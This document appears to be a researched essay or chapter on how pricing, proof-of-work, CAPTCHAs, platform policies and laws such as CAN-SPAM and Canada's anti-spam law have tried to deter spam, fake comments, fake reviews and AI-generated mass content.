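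Google gave site owners two months' notice of this policy, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2024 Spam Updates* (2024) reported, and began enforcing it in May. At first it exempted pages that the host closely supervised. Google's definition of close supervision, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies*, required the host's own staff, or freelancers working for them, to produce the content. Google removed this exemption in November. Its *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) states that third-party content meant to exploit the host's rankings is unacceptable, however much the host is involved.

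A host that receives a penalty can remove the pages, hide them from search engines or move them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Clarified Site Reputation Abuse Policy & Manual Actions* reports Google's warning that moving the pages to another section of the same site may look like evasion and bring wider penalties. Moving them to a new domain is usually fine, because a new domain has no reputation to exploit.

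Publishers objected that these partnerships help pay for journalism and that Google had made itself the judge of their business. The German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission in 2025, and publishers' associations raised similar concerns. In November 2025 the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, and aimed to finish within twelve months. It suspected that Google was demoting news sites for earning money in a common and legitimate way. Google called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim.

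The objection has some force because Google competes with the same publishers to sell advertising. But if a respected site could protect any page by hosting it, content farms would not need to build a reputation. The Commission's case concerns the fairness of the rule. Google has continued to act against spam more generally, and rolled out another update over almost four weeks in August and September 2025.

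### How much of the web does AI write?

Two sets of studies from 2025 compared AI use in new web pages with AI use in pages that people are likely to find. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, sampled 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It used a detector made by Surfer, a company that sells writing software, and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. Ahrefs, which sells search-analysis tools, used its own detector on 900,000 pages that it first found in April 2025. It counted pages with any AI text and, separately, pages that appeared to be entirely AI-written. Each firm also ran the detector it had used on pages that ranked in Google.

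| Study and measure | New pages | Pages ranking in Google |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite: more than half AI-written | about 50% | 14% |
| Ahrefs: at least some AI text | 74% | 87% |
| Ahrefs: entirely AI-written | 2.5% | 4.6% |

Graphite's figures suggest that Google keeps most AI-written articles away from readers. The firm estimated that the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Correcting for both errors widens the gap between ranking and new articles, because it lowers the AI share of ranking articles to about 10% and that of new articles only to about 48%. But part of the gap is due to age, since many ranking articles date from before 2022, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write them.

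Ahrefs found no such gap. Pages with some AI text and pages written entirely by AI were both more common among ranking pages than among new ones. Among the ranking pages, the share of AI text barely correlated with position. The two firms counted different things. Ahrefs would count a human article with one AI-written paragraph as containing AI text, while the other study would count it as human-written. Ahrefs' results fit Google's policy of judging pages by purpose, because many people use AI only to edit their own work.

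Neither firm measured how many people read the pages, but Graphite found that the AI share of new articles stopped rising after May 2024. It suggested that publishers had noticed how poorly such articles performed in search. The plateau would fit the break-even calculation if pages were not getting even the three or four views they needed, though Graphite did not test its explanation.

### When the search engine answers the question

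Google now puts an AI-written summary above many results, which may reduce a content farm's income more than any spam policy. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary, compared with 15% of those that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of the searches that produced one. Searches that produce summaries tend to be questions, and people may have been less likely to click on results for those anyway, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference.

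If clicks fall by half, a page must appear in twice as many searches to earn the same money. The short factual questions that eHow specialised in are also the easiest to answer without a click. But sites whose tests or reporting a summary relies on lose visitors too, and their pages cost much more than five cents to produce. Panda tried to send readers from poor pages to better ones, whereas a summary can keep them from visiting either.

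Poor pages can still do harm if an AI summary draws on them. Graphite found that about 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were AI-generated, slightly more than the share in Google's results. Readers can tell that an article is thin when they open it, but this is much harder when a fluent summary mixes its claims with those of better sources. A company may not need people to visit its pages if the summary recommends its product, so it still has a reason to publish in bulk even when the pages earn nothing from advertising.

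## Can charging senders stop abuse?

A charge on senders raises the cost per message in the break-even formula, so it acts before anything is sent, whereas Google's ranking and mail filters act only on pages already published and messages already sent. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) quotes Bill Gates's suggestion of a penny or less per email. He thought this would hardly trouble people who send a few messages a day but would trouble spammers who send millions.

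Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), tentatively put the response rate to spam at 0.003%. If each sale brings $50, the average message earns 0.15 cents, so a charge of one cent per email would turn a profitable mailing into a heavy loss. An honest user who sends 60 emails a day would pay 60 cents a day.

Charging senders might also lead people to read more of their mail. In Anderson and de Palma's model, recipients can't tell which messages are good before opening them, so they decide how many to open based on the average quality they expect. If a higher price drives out the worst messages, recipients may open more of the rest. Paper mail suggests this effect has limits. The cheapest American bulk rate in 2008 was 13.1 cents an item, yet 46% of bulk mail was thrown away or recycled unopened.

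### Paying with computing time

Postage requires someone to collect the money. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that senders spend computing time instead. Before sending a message, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that takes, for example, ten seconds to solve but only a hundredth of a second to check. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so every copy of a mailing needs a new solution. Solving a million puzzles must also take as long per puzzle as solving one, or bulk mailers would need less computing time per copy.

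Under Dwork and Naor's scheme, each user could keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail needed no puzzle. A central authority would also hold a secret shortcut for solving puzzles quickly, and would charge legitimate bulk mailers, such as conference organisers, for its use.

Adam Back came up with a similar scheme in 1997 without knowing of their work, and his version needs no central authority. Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes a method that works roughly like this for email:

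1. The sender's program writes a line of text with the recipient's address, the date and a random number.
2. It adds a counter to the line and computes a hash of the result.
3. If the hash, written in binary, starts with at least *k* zeros, the line is a valid token. Otherwise the program changes the counter and tries again.
4. The recipient's program computes the hash once and checks the zeros, the address and the date.
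5. It also keeps a list of the tokens it has accepted, so that nobody can use one twice, and deletes them from the list when they expire.

Nobody knows a faster method than trial and error, so the work needed is:

average number of tries = 2^k

Twenty zeros take about a million tries, and each further zero doubles the work. The recipient only ever needs one.

### How much work would stop spam?

Laurie and Clayton asked how long the puzzle would have to take. They estimated that the world's 260 million internet-connected machines sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, or roughly 100 each. About 40% came from mailing lists, which they exempted because a list could not solve a puzzle for every subscriber. That left about 60 per machine. These figures come from the corrected version of their paper, which fixed an arithmetical mistake in the first.

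Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who buys his own computers. Each costs about $1 a day to run, and he wants to make a $1 daily profit on it. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and they thought this price could return, because at a 0.003% response rate an advertiser would pay $33 per sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents, the spammer needs to send 2,000 messages a day from each machine. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes 43 seconds per message would limit each machine to about that number.

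A spammer with hijacked computers doesn't pay for the machines or the electricity, so Laurie and Clayton asked instead how to limit the total number of spam messages. To hold spam to 1% of legitimate mail, the puzzle must keep it below 250 million messages a day. If spammers control a million machines, the puzzle must limit each machine to an average of 250 messages a day, or one every 346 seconds.

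Laurie and Clayton then checked these limits against a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| Aim | Limit per machine per day | Time per message | Honest senders obstructed, judged by the day | Judged by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make spam unprofitable | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 0.62% | 5% |
| Hold spam to 1%, with a million hijacked machines | 250 | 346 seconds | 1.56% | 13% |

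(The paper prints the two hourly percentages in the opposite order, but the stricter limit must obstruct more people.) The hourly figures are more realistic, because a hijacked computer can solve puzzles all night, while many people turn on their computer and send all their email within an hour. At 346 seconds per email, they could send only ten in that hour.

The 43-second puzzle looks less harsh, but it depends on spammers paying for their computers. Laurie and Clayton also had to allow for spammers buying machines at least four times as fast as those honest people owned. After that adjustment, the limit for spammers was only about eight times what an average honest machine sent. They thought a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude.

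### A lower price for senders with a good record

Liu and Camp replied in *When Proof of Work Works* (2006) that honest senders and spammers need not do the same amount of computation. In their scheme, a new sender's computer works for about 350 seconds on each message, and the time falls to 10 seconds after 14 messages without spam. If the system detects a spam message, the longer time applies again for the next 14 messages. In a simulation with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52.

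False positives account for most of those 52 seconds. Each mistake means a harder puzzle for the next 14 messages, so a 1% error rate imposes the harder puzzle on about one honest email in eight. It is also unclear what the puzzle adds, since a filter that recognises 99% of spam could block that spam itself.

John Levine, a writer on email policy, objected in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* that spammers had many hijacked machines in reserve and could look up which ones had good reputations, then send from those. The machines' owners would find their mail held up and complain to their internet providers. One reader answered that a typical home computer sends too little mail to earn a reputation useful to spammers. That may be true of some reputation systems, but under Liu and Camp's settings 14 clean messages would be enough to earn one. Levine added that Dwork herself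 had agreed, in conversation with him, that hijacked machines made proof-of-work unusable.

### Deposits that the recipient can keep

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a charge that honest senders would usually get back. They called it an attention bond, and it works like this:

1. A recipient sets a deposit for strangers, for example 10 cents. People she already knows pay nothing.
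2. When a stranger writes to her, the system holds his message until he puts up the deposit.
3. She reads the message and either returns the deposit or keeps it.
4. If she wants to hear from him again, she adds him to her list of known senders.

Deposits are appealing because they rely on the sender, who knows what his message says, while a filter has to infer it. If he expects the recipient to be annoyed and keep his deposit, he has a reason not to write. In theory, a deposit can do better than a perfect filter. Suppose an advertiser would gain 20 cents from having a recipient read his advertisement, and she values the time it takes at 5 cents. A filter that follows her wishes would block it, but if she reads it and keeps his 10-cent deposit, both are better off.

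The recipient could keep every deposit, even from people she was glad to hear from. Loder and colleagues suggest that she might return some to gain a reputation for fairness, so that worthwhile senders keep writing to her. They also concede that some recipients would pretend to be interested in a subject to collect deposits from people who write to them about it.

Rao and Reiley raised the more serious objection that attention bonds would reward account hijacking. A criminal who controlled an account with money for deposits could have it write to his own addresses and keep the deposits, so he could profit without selling anything. Victims of botnets would then pay the charge, and criminals would have another reason to build botnets.

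Collecting the deposits would also be expensive. Levine's blog post *Attention Bonds* (2008) noted that PayPal was handling about 500,000 payments a day. If only one email in a hundred carried a deposit, the system would have to handle about a thousand times as many payments. Banks would also have to reject spammers' fake deposits for no pay. No large email provider adopted the idea.

### CAPTCHAs

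A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and difficult for software, such as choosing the pictures that show a bus. Solving one takes a few seconds of human attention. Websites often use CAPTCHAs to protect sign-up forms, which makes new identities harder to create.

By 2009 the price of getting CAPTCHAs solved had fallen to about $1 per thousand, because spammers could hire people in low-wage countries to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied these services in *Re: CAPTCHAs* and concluded that the puzzles had become a minor cost of doing business. If a spammer sends 100 messages from each new account, a tenth of a cent per account adds one cent to the cost of a thousand messages. An honest user who spends ten seconds on the same puzzle loses about 7 cents' worth of time at $25 an hour, roughly seventy times what the spammer pays per puzzle.

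At first, solving the puzzles with AI cost more than paying people to do it. A 2025 system using GPT-4o solved 60.7% of them at 2.4 cents each, 24 times the human price in 2009. That cost has since disappeared. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free models on an ordinary laptop to pass 92.6% of 500 sessions of Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service.

Websites usually allow several attempts at a puzzle, so an AI model can fail at first and still get through. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates that once a model solves more than 40% of puzzles on the first attempt, its chance of success within three attempts soon exceeds 80%. The models tested could almost never solve a few types of puzzle, including one that involves counting dice.

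Checking how a visitor solves a CAPTCHA works better than checking the answer alone. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten types of CAPTCHA, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on uncluttered pages. When eight of those types were run again with plausible clicks and mouse movements also required, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and no agent did better than 45%. Companies have released stronger models since, and nothing suggests that moving a mouse convincingly will stay difficult for long.

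Google now relies less on the puzzles. According to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, reCAPTCHA increasingly assesses visitors by their account and browsing history, and shows a puzzle when these are inconclusive. It has become largely a reputation system, in which visitors with little history have to solve puzzles.

### Effort as a hidden price

Many institutions charge senders time without meaning to. An employer who asks for a cover letter receives fewer applications than one who asks for a click, because a good letter takes time to write. That time also makes the letter a costly signal, an action that conveys information because it is worth doing only for people who have the quality it signals.

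Suppose a job is worth $500 to a freelancer, and a good application letter takes an hour of the freelancer's time, worth $25. A well-qualified applicant with a one-in-ten chance can expect to gain $50 from applying, so the letter is worth writing. An applicant with a one-in-a-hundred chance can expect only $5 and doesn't bother. The employer can therefore learn something about the applicant's qualifications from the letter, even if it contains no useful facts. If AI cuts the cost of writing it to a few cents, both will apply, with equally good letters.

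Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with written proposals. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay significantly more for a worker with a tailored proposal. Afterwards they were not, presumably because they could no longer learn much about a worker from tailoring.

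Comparing hiring before and after ChatGPT would mix this effect with other changes, such as a fall in demand for some kinds of work. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

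Those two percentages come from the simulation, which assumes that written proposals have become entirely useless. Employers can also use other evidence, such as a paid trial, which would shrink the effect. But the fall in what employers would pay for a tailored proposal comes from real bids, and it shows that the effort required of senders can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

Charging senders money doesn't automatically replace the lost signal. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Kraut and colleagues in which charging for email stamps made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages. But recipients did not take the postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

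### Fees and quotas since 2023

The effort of writing a story used to limit submissions, and short-story magazines were among the first to lose that protection. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 500 machine-written stories alongside 700 legitimate ones in under three weeks, and its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions. He decided against a reading fee because it would drive away too many honest authors. At $3 per submission, a writer who sells one story in a hundred attempts would pay $300 in fees for every sale. Clarke reopened submissions the following month with software that puts suspicious stories at the back of the queue, where a person can still read them. Submissions have stayed open and free, though someone has to keep the software up to date.

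Amazon has used a quota since September 2023, limiting self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. That still allows more than a thousand a year, so it can stop only the most extreme accounts. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled after language models became available, while average quality fell. The quota may have prevented a larger increase, but it didn't keep the number of new books at its earlier level.

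Quotas at academic conferences are much tighter, but they too restrain only people who submit a lot, so the total can still grow when more people each submit a little. AAAI, a large AI conference, let each author submit at most ten papers to its 2026 meeting. It received almost 29,000, more than twice as many as the year before, from over 75,000 authors, few of whom can have come near the limit. It is unclear how much of the growth was due to AI, since the field itself was expanding.

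IJCAI, another AI conference, combined a quota with a fee in 2026. It charged $100 per paper, but waived the fee if none of the authors had another submission, and promised to spend the money on supporting reviewers. The fee is aimed at people who submit several papers, but a student with only one paper, or her university, also has to pay if her supervisor is a co-author and has another submission.

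The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, requires outside review for some submissions instead of charging a fee. In October 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. It had been receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. The rule reduces the work for arXiv's volunteers but shifts it to journals and conferences that are also short of reviewers. Some open-source projects use a quota instead, limiting how many pull requests a newcomer can have open.

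### Proof-of-work returns

In 2025 many websites revived proof-of-work to slow down the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. These sites require the work from readers instead of senders, because a crawler that requests thousands of pages can overload a small site. The best-known tool is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025. It gives each new visitor a puzzle much like Hashcash's. The visitor's browser solves it, usually within seconds, and can then use the site for about a week without solving another.

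Early results were strong. When the GNOME software project installed Anubis, only 3% of 81,000 requests in two and a half hours got past the puzzle. Some of the other 97% may have come from people who gave up or whose browsers could not run the puzzle, but most probably came from crawlers.

The computing needed to solve Anubis's puzzles probably isn't what stopped the crawlers. In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that one cheap server would need about six minutes to solve the puzzles of all the roughly 11,500 sites then using Anubis. More likely, the crawlers could not run the program on the page at all. That protection lasts only until operators update their crawlers, and in the same month the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. Anubis gave its users several months of relief, which may be worth having from a free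 tool, and it still stops crawlers that haven't been updated.

### Who is priced out?

A flat charge is hardest on people with the least money. Levine pointed out that a two-dollar deposit would be minor for an American but a large part of a week's spare money for someone writing from an internet café in Ghana or Nepal. Many such people had no bank account, and a refundable deposit still excludes anyone who can't pay it upfront.

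Requiring computing time also burdens some senders more than others. Laurie and Clayton noted that a puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast computer of the time could take an hour or more on a handheld one. Later puzzles that depend on memory speed reduced the gap to about four times, but the owner of an old machine still waits longest. Picture CAPTCHAs exclude blind people unless the site offers an alternative, which attackers can also choose.

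An institution can waive a fee for those who cannot afford it, but deciding who qualifies adds to the reviewing work that the fee was meant to reduce. Making each sender's first item free, as IJCAI did, avoids that decision and protects most newcomers. This works only where identities are hard to replace, because an abuser with a thousand pseudonyms can send a thousand items for free.

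## Did laws deter spammers and other mass senders?

A legal penalty is also a price on abuse, but honest senders don't have to pay it. Legal deterrence should discourage a calculating abuser when:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the abuse

Suppose a spammer makes $100,000 a year and would lose $500,000 if a court found against him. The law deters him only if he thinks his chance of being caught is more than one in five a year. A fine matters only up to the amount he can pay, so a $10 million fine on someone with $50,000 in the bank counts as $50,000, unless he also faces prison.

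### The CAN-SPAM Act

The main American law on spam, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, took effect in January 2004. Companies could still email people without their consent, but they had to give accurate information about where a message came from, avoid deceptive subject lines, include a postal address and let recipients opt out. The Act created five new crimes. It also let state attorneys general, internet providers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sue violators. Recipients could not sue, and the Act overrode a California law, due to take effect on the same day, that would have let them claim $1,000 per message.

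Kigerl (2010), in *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act*, analysed 2.07 million spam emails from 1998 to 2008 and found that the Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam or on how much of it came from the United States. Most spammers ignored the rules. Of 1,133 advertisements received in five mailboxes in June 2004, only 14.3% had a descriptive subject line, a postal address and a working opt-out. Two years later, only 5.7% of 801 messages did. These samples are small, and they probably overstate compliance because they exclude obvious scams.

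Well-known companies, by contrast, mostly honoured opt-out requests. The Federal Trade Commission's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) describes a test of 100 leading online shops, all of which offered an opt-out and 89 of which honoured it. The Commission judged the Act effective partly for this reason. It also reported that less spam was reaching people's inboxes, but credited better filters for that.

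The Act did so little about other senders partly because most spam was probably illegal already. The Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) reports that staff examined about 1,000 spam messages in 2003 and found that 84.5% were deceptive on their face or advertised an illegitimate product. Someone selling fake medicines already risked prosecution for fraud, so a new requirement to include a postal address was unlikely to deter them.

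Spammers took that risk because they were hard to find. One large internet provider told the Commission that its bait accounts had collected 45 million spam messages in 2003, and that it could link only 2.6 million of them, about 6%, to a person. It identified 271 parties but had enough evidence to sue or even warn only 91. Finding those 91 took about 12,100 hours, or 133 hours each. If that 6% is a rough guide to a spammer's chance of being caught, the penalty had to be at least 17 times the gain to deter him. The true chance was probably lower, because an identified spammer might live abroad, and suing one who fought back could cost more than $2 million.

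In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2015) later analyzed 5.5 million messages from 1998 to 2013 and found some signs that enforcement helped when it happened. Months with more trials and convictions, or more total days of detention, tended to be followed by months with less spam. Fines made no difference, perhaps because many spammers could afford them. News reports of spammers being detained were associated with more spam, and Kigerl thought short detentions might have made the law look weak. These are correlations between monthly counts, and a study that tests several kinds of punishment may find a pattern by chance, so they are weak evidence for his recommendation of longer prison sentences.

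### Why there is no do-not-email list

Congress had also asked the Commission to plan a registry of people who did not want commercial email, like the Do Not Call Registry. The Commission advised against it, mainly because spammers could use the registry to find working addresses. Honest marketers would have to check their mailing lists against the registry to know which addresses to remove. A spammer could submit a list of guessed addresses in the same way and learn which ones were registered, and therefore in use.

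Several companies proposed storing only a hash of each address so that a thief could not read a stolen copy of the registry, but a spammer could still hash his own guesses and see which ones matched. Others suggested planting secret addresses in the registry, so that any mail to them would reveal misuse. But a spammer who only checked his own list against the registry would never find those addresses. Even if the Commission detected misuse, it usually could not tell who was responsible. It therefore wanted sender authentication in place first, which large mail providers did not require of bulk senders until 2024.

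### Canada's consent rule

Canada's anti-spam law, in force since July 2014, is stricter than the American one. Businesses need consent before they send commercial email, and the maximum penalty is C$10 million per violation. The security firm Cloudmark found that after the law took effect, spam sent from Canada fell by 37% and Canadians received 29% less email of all kinds, according to ITBusiness.ca's *CASL reduces spam received by Americans, but not Canadians*.

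The headline is hard to reconcile with the figures. Canadians received 29% less email after the law, and spam's share of it barely changed, from 16.5% to 16.6%. If those figures are right, Canadians also received about 29% less spam. Cloudmark had no comparison country, so its data can't show how much email would have fallen without the law.

*Study Reports Big Drop in Spam Following Canadian Anti-Spam Law Implementation* (Geist, 2015) quotes Cloudmark's own view that much of the missing email was marketing that was not technically spam but did not meet the new standard of consent. The head of a Vancouver anti-spam company told ITBusiness.ca that spammers abroad did not seem deterred. As in the United States, the law seems to have changed the behaviour of businesses that send email under their real names.

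These businesses complied even though penalties were rare. The law's enforcers issued just over C$3.2 million in penalties in almost ten years, less than a third of the maximum for a single violation, according to *Enforcement Highlights* (2024) from the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. In the six months to March 2026, the CRTC sent 11 warning or information letters and listed no penalties, while Canadians submitted 189,908 complaints, according to its *Enforcing Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL)* (2026). Recipients can't sue on their own behalf because that part of the law is not in force, as Mondaq notes. A legitimate business probably needs little deterrence, since breaking the rule would bring it only a few extra sales and put its reputation at risk.

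The CRTC has also warned domain name sellers that they can be liable if they help send phishing messages, knowingly or through negligence. These companies are much easier to find than the customers who send the messages.

### Faxes and telephone calls

American law gave recipients of junk faxes a remedy that email users never got. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 let anyone who received an unsolicited fax advertisement sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the sender had broken the law knowingly. If an advertiser made ten cents from each fax, one successful $500 claim for every 5,000 faxes would wipe out the profit. In 2001 a court in Georgia ordered a restaurant, Hooters of Augusta, to pay nearly $12 million to 1,321 recipients who had each received six faxes.

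Many junk faxes advertised local businesses, which had to identify themselves to attract customers, so recipients' lawyers could find them. It is unclear how much junk faxing the lawsuits prevented, since people were also giving up their fax machines. The lawsuits also targeted senders who had done little harm. Anda, a drug distributor, faced claims that could have reached $150 million for sending pharmacies faxes without an opt-out notice, although many of the pharmacies had agreed to receive them. In 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the rule that required the notice on faxes sent with permission.

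The Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003, worked very well at first. In a survey about six months later, 92% of people who had registered reported fewer telemarketing calls, and 25% reported none. The Federal Trade Commission said this was because most telemarketers were law-abiding businesses that cared about their reputations. It could usually identify the others, because telephone companies record the number each call came from to bill for it.

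Internet calling removed that advantage. A caller abroad could place huge numbers of calls for very little money and display any phone number he liked. Complaints to the Commission rose from about 580,000 in fiscal 2004 to more than 7 million in 2017, partly because more people had registered. Courts could still penalize large companies, and in 2017 one ordered the satellite-television company Dish Network to pay $280 million over telemarketing calls. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, had collected only $6,790 of the $208 million in robocall fines it had imposed since 2015.

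Knowing who is calling is not enough to stop the calls either. The FCC traced billions of car-warranty robocalls to a network, including companies in Panama and Hungary, run by two Californians, Roy Cox and Michael Jones, who were already banned for life from telemarketing. In July 2022 the FCC ordered American telephone companies to stop carrying the network's calls, and it later reported that car-warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%. It did not issue its $300 million fine until August 2023, so the blocking order must have caused that drop. Complaints of all kinds were down to about 2 million a year by 2024, though new rules on authenticating callers may also have helped.

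Legal deterrence requires a defendant that regulators can identify and bring to court. The Do Not Call Registry became less effective, even though penalties were not cut, because callers had become harder to trace and to bring to court. When regulators can't take action against a caller, they can sometimes act against a company that carries the calls.

### The seizure of Rustock

Courts have used the same approach against botnets. Rustock was a network of more than a million hijacked computers that took instructions from a few control servers, many of them in American data centres. Microsoft sued the unknown operators and obtained a court order to seize the servers. In March 2011 its staff and US marshals removed them, and the hijacked computers stopped sending spam.

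After the Rustock botnet went down, worldwide spam fell by 33.6% in two days, according to Symantec figures in Security Today's *Other Spam Botnets Taking Over After Rustock’s Demise* (2011). It then averaged about 33 billion messages a day, down from 52 billion the week before. Another botnet, Bagle, soon became the largest source of spam. Computerwoche reported that a third, Grum, seemed to take over some of Rustock's business, but Symantec said in June that spam had still not returned to its earlier level.

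A year later spam was still low. The security firm Commtouch counted 94 billion messages a day in early 2012, compared with about 150 billion just before the seizure. But CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) points out that spam had been falling since May 2010. Symantec's count had peaked at more than 225 billion a day in July 2010, according to Krebs on Security (2011), so most of the decline came before the seizure. (The two firms' totals differ too much to combine.)

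*Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, tries to separate the effects of 12 takedowns from the general trend. It uses ten years of data from a spam trap that had received 127 billion messages to measure the share of internet providers' customers whose machines were sending spam. The table shows five of the takedowns.

| Takedown | Change in the first week | Change after six weeks |
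|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | −17% | +45% |
| Bredolab, October 2010 | −12% | −17% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | −20% | −14% |
| Grum, July 2012 | −11% | +49% |
| Virut, January 2013 | −22% | +114% |

Only three of the 12 takedowns, including Rustock, were followed by a fall in spam that lasted six weeks. Even Rustock's result is uncertain, because the authorities disrupted another botnet, Coreflood, four weeks later. Edwards and colleagues could not fully separate the two effects, and they estimated a combined rise of 14% over the six weeks after Coreflood. They concluded that other measures probably did more to reduce spam, and they linked a later drop to new card-network rules that made it harder for spammers to take payments.

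Rustock itself did not come back. By September 2011 the number of infected addresses had fallen 74%, from 1.6 million to about 420,000 (Microsoft, 2011). Microsoft was still offering $250,000 for information leading to the operators' arrest and conviction. Because the seizure disabled the operators' equipment without punishing them, it showed other spammers that they could lose their servers but gave them little reason to fear prison.

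### Fake comments on net neutrality

Some mass senders want to influence a decision, and they may need to avoid being caught for only a few weeks. In 2017 the FCC asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

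About 8.5 million comments came from a $4.2 million campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry. Much of the money went to marketing firms that were supposed to sign up real supporters by offering rewards such as gift cards. Most of these firms instead invented people's consent, often using names and addresses they already had. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

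The marketing firms were American companies with contracts and bank accounts, so investigators could find them. Three paid a total of $4.4 million in 2021, and three more paid $615,000 in 2023. The industry group paid no penalty, and the Attorney General found no evidence that it knew about the fraud.

The firms' profits are unknown, but if they kept half of the $4.2 million, penalties of about $5 million would deter them only if they thought the chance of being caught was above 42%. The first penalties came four years after the comments and more than three years after the FCC repealed the rules, so they could deter only future campaigns. The case does not seem to have changed the incentives for the people who pay for such campaigns. They can avoid liability if they don't know how their contractors find supporters.

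### The rule on fake reviews

Before 2024, companies caught writing fake reviews could avoid paying anything. The cosmetics brand Sunday Riley had told its staff to post reviews of its products under false names. It settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 by promising not to do it again. When there was no financial penalty, even certain detection would have deterred only companies that feared bad publicity.

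A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. The Commission can seek more than $50,000 for each violation, but only from those who knew or should have known what they were doing. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies. It also cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed reviews from very little input, because it now considered the order an unjustified burden on AI innovation.

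With a penalty of $50,000 per fake review, a seller who gains $100 from each one should stop if the chance of being penalized is above one in 500. A well-known American brand may well think the chance is that high. But many Amazon sellers are based in China, where an American penalty is hard to collect, and they can open new accounts under other names. A penalty could be collected from Amazon itself, but the rule generally does not make a marketplace liable just for hosting other people's fake reviews.

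### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers ought to be easier to deter than almost anyone else, because they sign their court filings, need a licence to work, and face a judge who can punish them directly. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, made news around the world.

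Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions on AI-fabricated material. It listed about 120 cases in May 2025, more than 500 by November and over 1,000 by the spring of 2026. By late 2025 he was finding several a day, up from a few a month. Many of the cases involve people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose, but hundreds involve lawyers.

Judges responded with heavier penalties. In May 2025 two large law firms had to pay about $31,000 over one brief, and a later case in Oregon cost the lawyers more than $100,000. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama said that if fines and public embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. She removed three lawyers from the case before her and referred them to the state bar.

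The threat of punishment did not stop the problem from growing, even though courts could identify and punish the offenders. The penalties may still have had some effect, because the count doesn't measure the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain invented cases. That share may have fallen, since many more lawyers were using AI in 2026 than in 2023, and opponents and judges had learned to look for invented cases.

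Most of these lawyers did not set out to deceive anyone. Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes two hours, worth $600 to the lawyer, and a sanction would cost $5,000. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of being sanctioned for an invented case is more than 12%. A lawyer who trusts the software will estimate a much lower chance and skip the check. Higher fines help only if lawyers also learn how often AI invents cases.

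Courts and opposing parties can also check citations against published decisions, much as a bank checks a cheque against its customer's list of cheques issued. This exposes invented cases, however convincing their names. Somebody still has to read the real cases, because the check doesn't show whether the brief describes them correctly.

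## Why did cutting off payment hurt spammers?

A bank can close a spammer's account without taking him to court or even learning his real name, so cutting off payment is possible in many cases where legal deterrence fails. Losing payments also hurt spammers because so few of their messages led to a sale.

### Twenty-eight orders

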